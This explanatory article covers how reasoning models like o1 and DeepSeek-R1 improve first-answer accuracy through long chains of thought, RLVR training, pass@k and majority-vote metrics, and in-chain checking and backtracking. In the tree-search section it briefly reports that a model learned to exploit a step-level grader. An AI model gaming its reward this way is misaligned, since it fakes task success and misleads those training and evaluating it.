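# How reasoning models such as o1 raise first-answer accuracy by proposing and checking their own conjectures

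## What o1 and later reasoning models do before they answer

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it gives its answer. The chain is ordinary text, often thousands of words long, in which the model proposes conjectures (candidate answers, intermediate results or plans that it has not yet established), checks some of them, and starts again when one fails. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in a preview version on 12 September 2024, and it solved far more mathematics, science and programming problems on its first submitted answer than OpenAI's earlier models did. The reason writing first helps so much is not obvious, since the model usually receives no new information while it writes. One explanation is that proposing and checking conjectures within a single chain can partly replace making many separate attempts.

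o1 itself is now out of service. OpenAI announced its retirement in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* dates the shutdown to 23 October 2026, a few weeks before the release of its latest successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The successors work for much longer: Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture by an OpenAI researcher, put o1's working time at seconds, that of the next model, o3, at minutes, and that of current systems built around such models at days or weeks.

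### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed in advance. The two open models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) share a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A simple program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The program adds the token to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

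A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The model's raw output is a score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the program turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 2, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Close to zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time. Higher temperatures make the text more varied but less coherent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a few months after o1. The company used a temperature of 1 for most of the training but lowered it to 0.7 in the last stage, because higher values there produced incoherent text.

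Two runs on the same problem can therefore differ a lot. If one run begins by factoring an equation and another by squaring both sides, every later token in each run depends on that first step. The first run may finish in ten lines while the second never reaches a solution. For a hard problem, it is misleading to ask what the model's answer is, because the model defines a probability for each possible answer and a single run samples one of them.

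### Chain of thought

A model that has to answer at once must work out the answer in the computation used to produce a token or two, and that amount does not grow with the difficulty of the question. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, has 36 layers and uses about 5.1 billion parameters for every token.

Models can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. Rush and Ritter give a school problem as an example in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, their lecture slides from autumn 2024. Three baskets each hold 9 apples, 15 oranges and 14 bananas, and a fourth holds two fewer of each fruit. The model writes that each of the first three baskets holds 9 + 15 + 14 = 38 pieces, that those three hold 114 in total, that the fourth holds 7 + 13 + 12 = 32, and that all four hold 146. No line needs more than one small calculation. Once 38 is written down, it is part of the text the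 model uses to compute the next line, so the model doesn't have to calculate it again.

In symbols, with $x$ for the problem, $z$ for the chain and $y$ for the final answer, the slides write

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The model samples a chain of reasoning and then an answer that depends on it, so its chance of being right is an average over all the chains it might have written, weighted by how likely each one is. The right answer can be nearly certain or nearly impossible depending on the chain, so anything that makes good chains more likely raises the accuracy of a single run.

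The same mechanism carries errors forward. If the model had written 39 for the first basket, the later lines would have used 39 too, and the total would have come out as 149 even though every later step was correct. Only a later line that rechecks the first sum can fix the error. Language models wrote chains of thought on request well before o1. But ordinary models rarely went back over their own work or tried a second approach, as DeepSeek observed in *DeepSeek-R1*, while o1 routinely did both.

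### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI attributed o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. According to OpenAI, this training taught the model to notice and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and change its approach when the current one was failing.

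Two plots accompanied the claim, both showing o1's accuracy on the AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the computation used for training, and the other against the computation used for thinking during the test. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The computation axes were logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required a multiple of the computation needed for the last one.

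OpenAI also published a few complete chains of thought from the preview version. In one passage that Rush and Ritter reproduce, the model manipulates a polynomial, writes that this may not help without specific terms, and turns to polynomials already given in the problem. In another, it copies out an answer option, asks whether the option is a good explanation, and writes "Hmm." These examples show conjectures and checks in the same text, but because they were hand-picked, they cannot show how often such checks occur or whether they help.

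OpenAI hid the raw chains from users and displayed a summary written by the model. It wanted to monitor the chains for signs of problems such as manipulation of the user, so it could not train them to be polite, and it did not want to show the public unpolished chains. OpenAI also listed competitive advantage as a factor. That probably explains the other gaps in the announcement, which did not give the model's size, list the training problems, describe the reward or learning algorithm, or explain how OpenAI had varied the thinking time in the second plot. Three months later, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), which tried to work out how to reproduce o1, noted that there was still no technical report.

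### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

DeepSeek did publish its method. Its core is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the code submitted for a programming task on a set of tests.

A single training step works as follows. The current model writes 16 complete attempts at one question, each with its own chain. The checker gives every correct attempt a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0. (DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to the required format, which cancels out if all 16 attempts comply.) The training program then scores each attempt $i$ against the rest of its group:

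$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, and each correct attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts a little more likely in their places and the tokens in the wrong attempts a little less likely. It limits the size of the adjustment and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek trained the version called R1-Zero this way, using 32 questions at a time for 10,400 steps, with no other training on top of the base model.

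If only one of the 16 attempts is correct, its score is nearly 4, so training strongly reinforces that rare success. If none is correct, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already reaches the right answer occasionally.

The checker grades only the final answer, not the chain, so it does not distinguish insight from padding, or a clean derivation from one that went wrong and recovered. If rechecking a sum becomes more common in training, the likely reason is that chains with that step ended in right answers more often than chains without it. Nobody has to write model examples of good checking. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, describes a small case in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). His team left an RLVR run going for longer than was useful, and the model began to write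 phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain. The case also shows that training can make a model write such phrases more often than it needs to.

### Tree search or a single chain

In the months after o1's release, researchers disagreed about what it did before answering. Some thought it ran a tree search, in which the model writes several candidates for the next step, a scoring model rates them, and a controlling program extends the promising branches and abandons the others. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known variety, also passes results back up the tree to guide later choices. DeepMind's AlphaZero used it to master chess and Go. Others thought o1 had no separate scoring model or controlling program, and that it generated one token after another, trying and abandoning approaches within the text itself.

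If a controlling program prunes the branches of reasoning, then much of o1's accuracy comes from that program and its scoring model. If there is only one chain, the model has to reject bad steps through its own checks, with no outside grader to correct them.

It was reasonable to suspect that o1 used tree search. AlphaZero had combined reinforcement learning with search to great success, and OpenAI's second plot suggested that thinking time could be adjusted, which widening or narrowing a search would naturally allow. *Scaling of Search and Learning* included search among the four components of its recipe. Rush and Ritter listed an AlphaZero-style method among four candidate explanations, but noted several points against it: its complexity, the resources needed to keep many unfinished chains open, and remarks by OpenAI's own staff. Lambert at first guessed that o1 used a shallow search in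 which a verifier judged each step.

He then changed his mind and argued that a plot like OpenAI's can be produced without search. One could sample many answers to every exam problem from a model that has no setting for how long it reasons, group the answers by length with each problem well represented in every group, and compute each group's accuracy. If longer chains do better, the result is a curve like OpenAI's. This doesn't prove that OpenAI made its plot that way, but it makes the plot poor evidence of tree search.

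Better evidence comes from OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which describes o1 as a language model that writes an extended chain of thought, and that tests and refines its programs "over the course of a single sample". o1 could also run its code, so some of these checks had help from outside the chain. The paper also describes o1-ioi, a separate system that OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. For each subtask, o1-ioi drew 10,000 solutions, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups partly with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to 50 solutions. OpenAI presents these as hand-designed steps added to o1, which would make little sense if o1 had already been running a search of its own. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, also called the o-series models still "just" language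 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

OpenAI's later gpt-oss models have adjustable reasoning effort without a tree search. OpenAI trained them with techniques similar to those behind o3 and published the weights, so anyone can run them token by token. A keyword in the instructions sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and a higher setting makes the average chain longer. On the 2024 AIME, without tools, the larger model's accuracy rose from 56% to 80% to 96% across the three settings. A single chain can therefore produce this kind of improvement, but the gpt-oss models came out a year after o1, so their results don't establish how o1 achieved its own.

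DeepSeek's model, R1, provided more direct evidence on the dispute. It came close to o1's results with one chain of reasoning per answer, and the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason rewarded final answers without grading the steps. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, but text branches far more widely than chess. When its engineers capped the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions, and they found it hard to train a model that could reliably score half-finished reasoning. They also tried rewarding individual steps but gave that up, partly because the model learned to exploit the step grader. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that these failures do not show the methods to be unworkable. Others soon reproduced the simpler approach publicly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes one such replication, Open-Reasoner-Zero, from February 2025, which used simple rule-based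 rewards and has public code, data and weights.

R1 achieved performance like o1's without a search tree, but that does not prove o1 lacked one. The closest thing to confirmation is a message from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, quoted in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, which said that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. The word "some" means o1 may also have used ideas that DeepSeek did not find. Still, together with OpenAI's own description of o1, the message makes it much more likely that o1 answered users' questions with a single chain of thought than with a tree search.

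It is less certain how o1 learned to write such chains. Rush and Ritter point to a training method that would satisfy both camps. Developers would run a tree search, flatten the tree into one continuous text with its dead ends left in, and train the model to write similar texts. The model would then answer with a single chain but would have learned to backtrack from examples of tree search. OpenAI's disclosures about o1 don't rule this out.

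## Pass@1, pass@k and majority vote

A model's answer to a problem can change from run to run, so its accuracy on that problem is a probability $p$, the chance that one complete attempt ends in the right answer. On an easy problem $p$ may be close to 1, and on a very hard one it may be 0.001.

### Pass@1

Pass@1 is the average of $p$ over all the problems in a test. A model with $p = 0.9$ on one problem and $p = 0.3$ on another has a pass@1 of 0.6 on the two together.

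Running the test once gives a poor estimate of pass@1. The 2024 AIME set contains 30 problems, according to *Seek in the Dark* (2025), so one lucky or unlucky answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 64 runs on this set by a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The mean score was 69.2%, but single runs ranged from 56.7% to 80.0%.

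For this reason DeepSeek drew 64 answers to every AIME question, at a temperature of 0.6, and reported the share that were correct. Always choosing the most likely token would have removed the randomness, but *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this made long answers more repetitive and scores less stable between versions of the model.

The value of $p$ also depends on how much the model is allowed to write, because an answer that hits the token limit counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested a small reasoning model on 1,000 problems and found that a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of its answers, while a limit of about 32,000 cut off 5.6%.

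### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct, again averaged over problems. Many papers call it coverage. On a single problem each attempt fails with probability $1 - p$, so all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The measure became standard through work on computer programs, where running tests can show whether an attempt is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The paper shows three of its test problems, on which Codex had a $p$ of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, ten attempts would solve the middle problem with probability 0.84 and the hardest with probability 0.05. A hundred attempts would solve the hardest with probability 0.39.

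The formula requires independent attempts, but the model conditions each conjecture in a chain of thought on the earlier ones. A chain with ten conjectures can therefore do better or worse than ten separate attempts.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Testers draw $n$ samples for a problem, count the $s$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. With $n = 10$ samples, $s = 2$ of them correct, and $k = 3$, there are 120 possible groups, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The pass@3 estimate is therefore $1 - 56/120 \approx 0.53$.

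A simpler method is to estimate $p$ as 2/10 and put that into the first formula, which gives $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is too low on average. Suppose, for example, that $p$ is 0.5, so that pass@2 is 0.75, and a tester draws two samples. There is a 25% chance that neither is correct, a 50% chance that one is, and a 25% chance that both are. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for an average of 0.625. The other estimate gives 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.75. It is correct on average in general because any $k$ of the $n$ samples are themselves $k$ independent attempts, which all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$.

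An estimate of pass@k can be right on average but still noisy. When $k$ equals the number of samples $n$, a problem scores 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that model rankings become unstable as $k$ approaches $n$. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and used values of $k$ only up to 100.

The best temperature also changes with $k$. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so when there are many, at least one is more likely to be correct.

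### What the average hides

For a whole test, the calculation has to treat each problem separately and average afterwards:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right]$$

Putting the average $p$ into the single-problem formula gives the wrong pass@k, sometimes by a wide margin. Suppose a model has $p = 0.5$ on both problems of one test, and 0.99 and 0.01 on the two problems of another. Its pass@1 is 0.5 on each test. Its pass@10 is 0.999 on the first test but only 0.55 on the second, because the success rate on the easy problem has almost no room to rise and the rate on the hard one rises only from 0.01 to just under 0.1.

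Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, compare a model A that solves each problem half the time with a model B that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but with more attempts A approaches 1 while B stays at 0.5, so pass@1 alone is a poor guide to how much a model could gain from trying again. Dragoi and colleagues suggest reporting the share of problems on which $p$ reaches some chosen level. Model A scores 1 at a level of 0.2 and 0 at a level of 0.8, while B scores 0.5 at both.

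When $k$ is large, pass@k can count lucky guesses and right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Any $p$ above zero pushes pass@k towards 1 as $k$ grows, though this can take many attempts. Yang notes that 256 attempts succeed with probability 0.92 when $p$ is 0.01, but only 0.025 when $p$ is 0.0001. If a problem has few possible answers, guessing is enough. Dragoi and colleagues tested one model on probability exercises whose answers took only 30 different values, and with 8,192 attempts per exercise it gave the right answer at least once on all of them. Blind guessing on a question with four options has a pass@10 of 0.94. Guessing works much less often on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but a thousand random guesses would still include the right number 63% of the time.

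### Majority vote

Majority vote turns many samples into one answer without a grader. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for chains of thought. The model writes $k$ separate chains, a program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each and ignores the reasoning, and the submitted answer is the most frequent one:

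$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

If five chains end in 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, a majority vote gives 18. Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 samples. The idea is that faulty chains are less likely than sound ones to agree, because there are many ways to go wrong.

Despite its name, a majority vote only requires the winning answer to get more votes than any other. Suppose $p = 0.4$ and the wrong attempts are spread over ten answers with probability 0.06 each. A vote over many attempts is then almost always right. But if a single wrong answer has probability 0.5, the vote is almost always wrong. This is why voting stops improving on such problems while pass@k continues to rise.

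Majority vote needs answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work directly for programs or proofs, since two correct ones rarely have the same text. It also needs at least three samples to improve on the first answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that two answers either agree or tie, so if ties go to the earlier answer, the vote always returns the first.

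OpenAI and DeepSeek call a majority vote over 64 samples cons@64, short for consensus, and it is easy to confuse with pass@1 in a chart. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it reported 93.3% on that year's AIME, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at 86.6%. The 93.3% was a cons@64 score, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025), and Grok 3's pass@1 was 77.3%.

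### Coverage and selection

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the $k$ samples is correct. It does not measure what a user would get, because picking out the correct sample requires a grader that can always identify a right answer. Chen and colleagues call this grader an oracle. For some tasks a real substitute exists, such as a good set of tests for a program or software that checks a formal proof line by line. For an ordinary mathematics question, the grader would need the true answer, and a user who already had it would not need the model.

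Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of its test problems with one sample, and produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them within 100 samples. When Chen and colleagues instead submitted the sample whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, a rough measure of the model's confidence, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems. For another 33%, the samples included a correct program but this rule did not select it.

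Yang and colleagues write the relation as an identity. A submission chosen from a set of samples can be right only if the set contains a right answer, so

$$\text{final accuracy} = P(\text{a correct answer is present}) \times P(\text{it is chosen} \mid \text{one is present})$$

The first factor is coverage. The second measures selection, which is any rule for picking an answer without knowing the correct one. With a single sample there is nothing to choose, so the second factor is 1 and the product is pass@1. Choosing at random among several samples also gives pass@1, whatever the coverage, so extra samples help only if the selection beats chance. With $p = 0.2$ and three samples, coverage is 0.49 and a random choice finds a correct answer 41% of the time when one is present, so overall accuracy is still 0.2.

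The identity is true by definition, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows where a system loses correct answers. They had several models write three candidate answers to each problem and then choose among their own candidates. Qwen3-Next produced a correct candidate for 38 of 60 mathematics problems but submitted a correct answer for only 30. It had got 31 when answering once, so the extra computation did not improve its score, because it chose badly among its candidates.

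Another model, GLM-5, generated at least one correct program for 88 of 100 programming problems but submitted a correct one for only 55. In 27 of the 33 lost cases, the selection step returned no usable choice, so poor judgement accounts for at most six of the losses. Simply submitting the candidate that passed the most public examples would have solved 87 problems.

The gap can grow much wider with thousands of samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers per problem from a small Llama model on competition mathematics. At least one answer was correct for 98.4% of the problems, but the best result from voting or a trained scoring model was 41.4%, or about 42% of the problems where a correct answer was available.

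The results of o1-ioi, OpenAI's system for the informatics olympiad, fit the same pattern. It scored 213 points with its selection procedure, but would have averaged 156 if it had chosen its 50 submissions per problem at random. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions and used the contest's judging as the oracle in place of the selection procedure, the system scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

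### o1's scores on the AIME and GPQA Diamond

OpenAI published pass@1 and cons@64 scores for o1, o1-preview and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time and had no comparable training in long reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
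| AIME 2024 | cons@64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | cons@64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

In the text of the announcement, GPT-4o's AIME score with one sample is 12% instead of 9.3%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which is less than one problem out of 30 and doesn't affect what follows.

On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with one sample, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. Since a submitted answer has to be among the samples, o1's pass@1000 must have been at least 93%, well above its single-sample accuracy. The ten-point gain from 83% to 93% can't be attributed to the scoring function alone, because the number of samples also increased.

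DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows a similar gap after training. Its pass@1 on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning, and majority voting still raised the trained model's score to 86.7%.

On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, voting raised o1's score by only 0.7 points, or between one and two of the 198 questions, although o1 was still getting more than a fifth of them wrong. In biology, the vote scored slightly lower than a single answer, at 68.4% against 69.2%. Perhaps o1 gave the same answer every time to most questions, right or wrong. Or voting may have corrected some answers and made nearly as many others wrong. OpenAI published no results for individual questions, so we can't tell from the table which happened. Pass@64 wouldn't be very useful on this test, because random guessing would score close to 100%.

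Both tests have since become too easy to show such gaps clearly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares recent open-weight models that score 97% to 99% on the 2026 AIME and 87% to 93.5% on GPQA Diamond.

In OpenAI's table, o1 scored 74.4% on the AIME with its first answer, reached through one long chain of thought, while GPT-4o scored 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 short attempts. An oracle choosing among GPT-4o's 64 answers might have done much better, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's pass@64, or any score for the base model from which it trained o1. Since o1 reached 74.4% without an oracle, an explanation of its accuracy has to show how a single chain can achieve at pass@1 what would otherwise take many samples and a grader that has the correct answers.

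## Conjecture, check and retreat within one chain of thought

A single chain of thought can hold several attempts at the same problem, along with the model's reasons for dropping the failed ones. Each attempt starts from a conjecture, such as a candidate answer or a plan. A later step checks the conjecture, for example by comparing its result with what the problem asks for. To backtrack, the model abandons a line of reasoning and continues from an earlier point in the chain. The failed attempt stays in the text because the model can't delete what it has written.

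Researchers often study these moves on Countdown, a number puzzle. The player receives a few numbers and has to combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the example of reaching 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. If the solution has to use each number once, a chain might run like this:

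| Text in the chain | Move |
|---|---|
| 30 is close to 32, so perhaps adjust it with the small numbers. | Conjecture (a plan) |
| 30 + 3 = 33, and 33 − 4 = 29. | Deduction |
| 29 is not 32, and 25 is still unused. | Check, failed |
| Adjusting 30 won't work. Back to the four numbers. | Backtracking |
| 32 is 8 × 4. Can 25, 30 and 3 make 8? | Conjecture (a new plan) |
| 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. | Deduction |
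| 8 × 4 = 32, and each number appears once. | Check, passed |
| The answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. | Final answer |

A model that stopped after the second line would have submitted an expression that equals 29, which is wrong. The check in this chain is an implicit self-verification, meaning that the model compares the result with the target as it reasons, without an outside grader, a separate verifier or an instruction to check.

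Checking a Countdown answer is much easier than finding one. A player who combines four numbers two at a time has up to 36 choices for the first step, 18 for the second and 6 for the third, or 3,888 sequences in all. Checking a proposed expression takes three simple calculations.

### Kinds of check

In mathematics, a common check is to substitute a candidate solution back into the original equation. One problem printed in *DeepSeek-R1* asks for the sum of the real solutions of

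$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x \qquad (a > 1)$$

Squaring twice removes the square roots but can introduce false solutions. For $a = 3$, the squared equation has four solutions: 1, −2, and roughly 2.30 and −1.30. Only $x = 1$ satisfies the original equation. A model that skipped substituting the solutions back into the original equation would add up all four and get 0 instead of 1.

Small cases can test a general result. If the model derives $(\sqrt{4a-3} - 1)/2$ as the answer for every $a$, it can set $a = 3$ and get 1, which agrees with the direct calculation. Agreement in one case doesn't prove the formula, though a mismatch would refute it.

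A model can also check a result by computing it another way. It might calculate 38 × 47 as 1,520 + 266 and then as 1,880 − 94, getting 1,786 both times. Repeating the same steps is a weaker check, because the model can make the same mistake again. DeepSeek's best-known example of reflection is this weaker kind. An intermediate version of R1-Zero, working on the equation above, had squared twice when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and flagged an "aha moment". It then returned to the original equation and began squaring again. The printed excerpt ends there, so it doesn't show whether the second attempt helped.

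Finally, a model can test its answer against the conditions in the problem. In another chain from the DeepSeek paper, the model plans a small dictionary program and walks through the example supplied with the task. It adds an entry for "Apple", looks up "Apple", then looks up "Banana", which should produce a message that there is no such entry. At this stage the model predicts what the code would do without running it, so a wrong prediction can make the check wrong.

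### Checks outside the chain

In other methods, something outside the chain of thought decides what to test or what to keep. With an outside verifier, the judgement comes from something other than the solving model, such as program tests or a second model trained to score answers. In prompted self-critique, a program sends a finished answer back to the model in a new call with an instruction to look for errors, so the check happens whether or not the model had reason to doubt the answer. In tree search, a controlling program chooses the branches, and a majority vote selects the most common answer without testing any.

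Gandhi and colleagues point out that methods directing the search from outside the model often repeat work, because each attempt is usually made without information from the others. In a single chain, the model can avoid trying 30 + 3 − 4 again, or use the fact that the result, 29, was only 3 short of the target. But a wrong assumption can also carry over from one attempt to the next.

### Labelling and counting the moves

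The simplest way to measure reflection is to count the words that suggest it. DeepSeek had three people choose ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and counted them in R1-Zero's chains during training. The count rose five- to sevenfold. The measure is crude because the list also includes "but" and "however", and because longer chains contain more of every word.

Gandhi and colleagues instead had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each chain and count four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (splitting a problem into intermediate steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target, as in the step from 32 to 8 × 4).

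Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, reused these definitions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the labeller and compared its counts with a person's on 80 chains. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for verification and 0.92 for backtracking, but only 0.56 for subgoal setting and 0.58 for backward chaining. The counts for verification and backtracking are therefore more reliable than the other two.

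Even a good labeller can miss checks that the model does not write out. Late in training, one model that Gandhi and colleagues studied stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just listed expressions until it reached the target. It was presumably still comparing each result with the target, since it stopped at the right one.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label every step in 100 chains from an updated version of R1 and 100 from gpt-oss-120b, on the same problems. They showed it each step together with the previous one and asked it to choose among four labels: propose (a new idea, hypothesis or alternative path), deduce (a direct inference from what came just before), verify, and backtrack.

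| | R1 (updated) | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per chain | 260 | 113 |
| Propose | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Deduce | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Verify or backtrack (the remainder) | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Chance that another proposal follows a proposal | 53% | 34% |

Explicit checks and retreats are a small part of both models' chains, about 12 steps in an average R1 chain and 3 in an average gpt-oss chain. The labels matched those of human experts on 92.5% of 200 sampled steps. But at these rates only about eight of the 200 would have been checks or retreats, so we can't infer much from the overall agreement about how well the labeller recognised them. All the chains ended in correct answers, so the study can't show whether failed chains contain fewer checks.

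R1 makes many proposals it does not follow up. To test whether these were useful, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on chains from either R1 or gpt-oss, using about 500,000 problems. The models trained on gpt-oss chains averaged between 4.8 and 21 points higher across five mathematics tests than those trained on R1 chains. Removing the 10% of R1's chains with the most branching language raised one model's average by 3.6 points, while removing the longest 20% lowered it by 6.5. At least for training, frequent jumps to new ideas were not useful, although long chains were.

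Reasoning models make these moves more often than ordinary models built from the same base. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for length, chains from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B were 29 percentage points more likely to contain an objection such as "Wait, that can't be right" than chains from its ordinary counterpart. They also strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in a small model trained on R1's answers. This added about six verifications per chain and raised Countdown accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, although by their statistical estimate the four behaviours accounted for less than a quarter of the gain.

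### How a reward for answers can produce checks

RLVR never rewards a check directly, but it can still make checks more common. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts at a question include a check, and that 4 of these end in the right answer. Of the 8 attempts without a check, only 1 does. The mean reward is 5/16, so DeepSeek's scoring formula gives each correct attempt about 1.48 and each wrong one about −0.67. The attempts with a check then have an average score of

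$$\frac{4 \times 1.48 - 4 \times 0.67}{8} \approx 0.4$$

and those without one have an average of about −0.4. Training therefore makes the words that begin a check more likely. If none of the 16 attempts had contained a check, there would have been nothing of the kind to reinforce.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known example. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during the training that raised its AIME score. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, its accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Most of the later improvement therefore came on hard problems, where a first idea is more likely to fail.

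The word "wait" was almost absent from R1-Zero's early chains, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may have led the model to start again more often, and DeepSeek did not run a comparison to separate the two effects.

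### Base models that already check

If training can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, models that start with different behaviors should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both were initially poor at Countdown. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. From around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate as it verified and backtracked more, while Llama hardly did either at any point in training.

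Before this training began, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size and rarely backtracked. Reinforcement learning may therefore have amplified checking that R1-Zero's base model already did occasionally, although DeepSeek's word counts aren't enough to confirm this.

Because Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, the researchers next changed the models' reasoning habits directly. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Countdown chains with particular behaviours, fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 of these chains, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen when the chains included backtracking. It stayed at about 30% to 35% when the chains were empty or contained only placeholder text of the same length, so extra tokens alone did not help.

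Training on chains that used the four behaviours but ended in wrong solutions worked just as well as training on chains that ended in right ones. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correct answers. A chain that never finds the solution can still calculate correctly and reject 29 for the right reason, so the model may have learned sound checking from failed searches. The result therefore doesn't show that bad checks are as useful as good ones.

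In models that started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. Verification and backtracking suit the puzzle, where a player can get far by trying combinations and comparing each with the target, but other tasks might favour other behaviours.

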